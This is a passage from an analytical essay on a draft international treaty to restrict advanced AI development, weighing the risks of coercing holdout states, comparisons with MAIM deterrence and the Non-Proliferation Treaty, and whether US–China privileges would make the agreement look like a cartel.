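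That difference in beliefs is dangerous because a holdout probably thinks its project is safe and may see an attack on it as ordinary aggression. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence requires the major states to share some basic beliefs, and that a state that cannot sabotage a threatening rival by other means might see few alternatives to escalation. Measures short of force can also raise tensions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that aggressive American efforts to slow Chinese AI risk conflict and set back a global safety framework.

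MIRI's 2025 comparison of strategies rated the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage (MAIM) and low under a coordinated global halt. But a halt would be global only if every capable state accepted it. If a nuclear-armed state refused, the members might need the same threats that make MAIM dangerous. One advantage of the draft treaty over MAIM is that its limits are public, so a holdout would know in advance what might provoke the members instead of having to guess.

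Supporters of coercion can also reply that doing nothing is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear escalation, and does not try to settle which risk is greater. Members would have other options before using force. Russia has no legal supply of American chips, for example, so a coalition that included China could make a large Russian project very difficult without an attack. Force would matter most if a holdout already had the chips it needed, or if a small cluster became sufficient for its project.

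Members might also have fewer holdouts to coerce than this discussion suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes that every state would gain by defecting from a moratorium on superintelligence, and argues that self-interest could lead states to support one. If governments came to see superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, members would mainly have to provide evidence and assurance. They would still need a way to deal with any government that was not persuaded.

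### Would it look like a cartel?

Other countries could reasonably suspect that the United States and China were protecting their lead. American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they had already trained, and nobody else could train models as powerful. A French company that wanted to use 10^23 FLOP would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. The two countries would also see everything the inspectors learned, and they could amend the agreement for all members without a vote. A member that disliked an amendment would have to give up its large clusters to leave.

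India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a similar division between privileged and ordinary members. An AI agreement that created such a division could produce the holdouts it was meant to prevent, especially among governments that already doubt the danger. Heavy penalties might persuade some of them to join. But in Nordhaus's simulation, a very demanding club attracted fewer members than a moderate one, and the draft would be far more demanding than any voluntary AI agreement so far.

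Defenders of the draft can point out that its future limits apply equally to the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted five nuclear powers. The two countries would pay the regular budget and give up the most valuable projects. Giving only these two states a veto would also allow quick decisions. MIRI expects most countries with many advanced chips to join because they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

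Some evidence suggests that states will accept American leadership on AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten countries signed the declaration, which is meant to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of such technology. They include India and Israel, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China is not among the ten, and keeping a technology from others is much easier for states to accept than giving it up themselves.

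A broader council could reduce the suspicion. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, would create a council with 15 seats. Five would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to states elected by all the treaty's members, and most decisions would need only a majority. Russia, France and Britain would have more reason to join because each would hold a permanent seat. India has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council and would not get one on this council either.

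The United States and China would have only two of the council's 15 votes, and might refuse to join a body that could overrule them on their most important technology. One compromise would require both a majority of the council and the consent of both countries. Other states could then block a decision they thought unfair, but could not force one on the two countries whose participation matters most.
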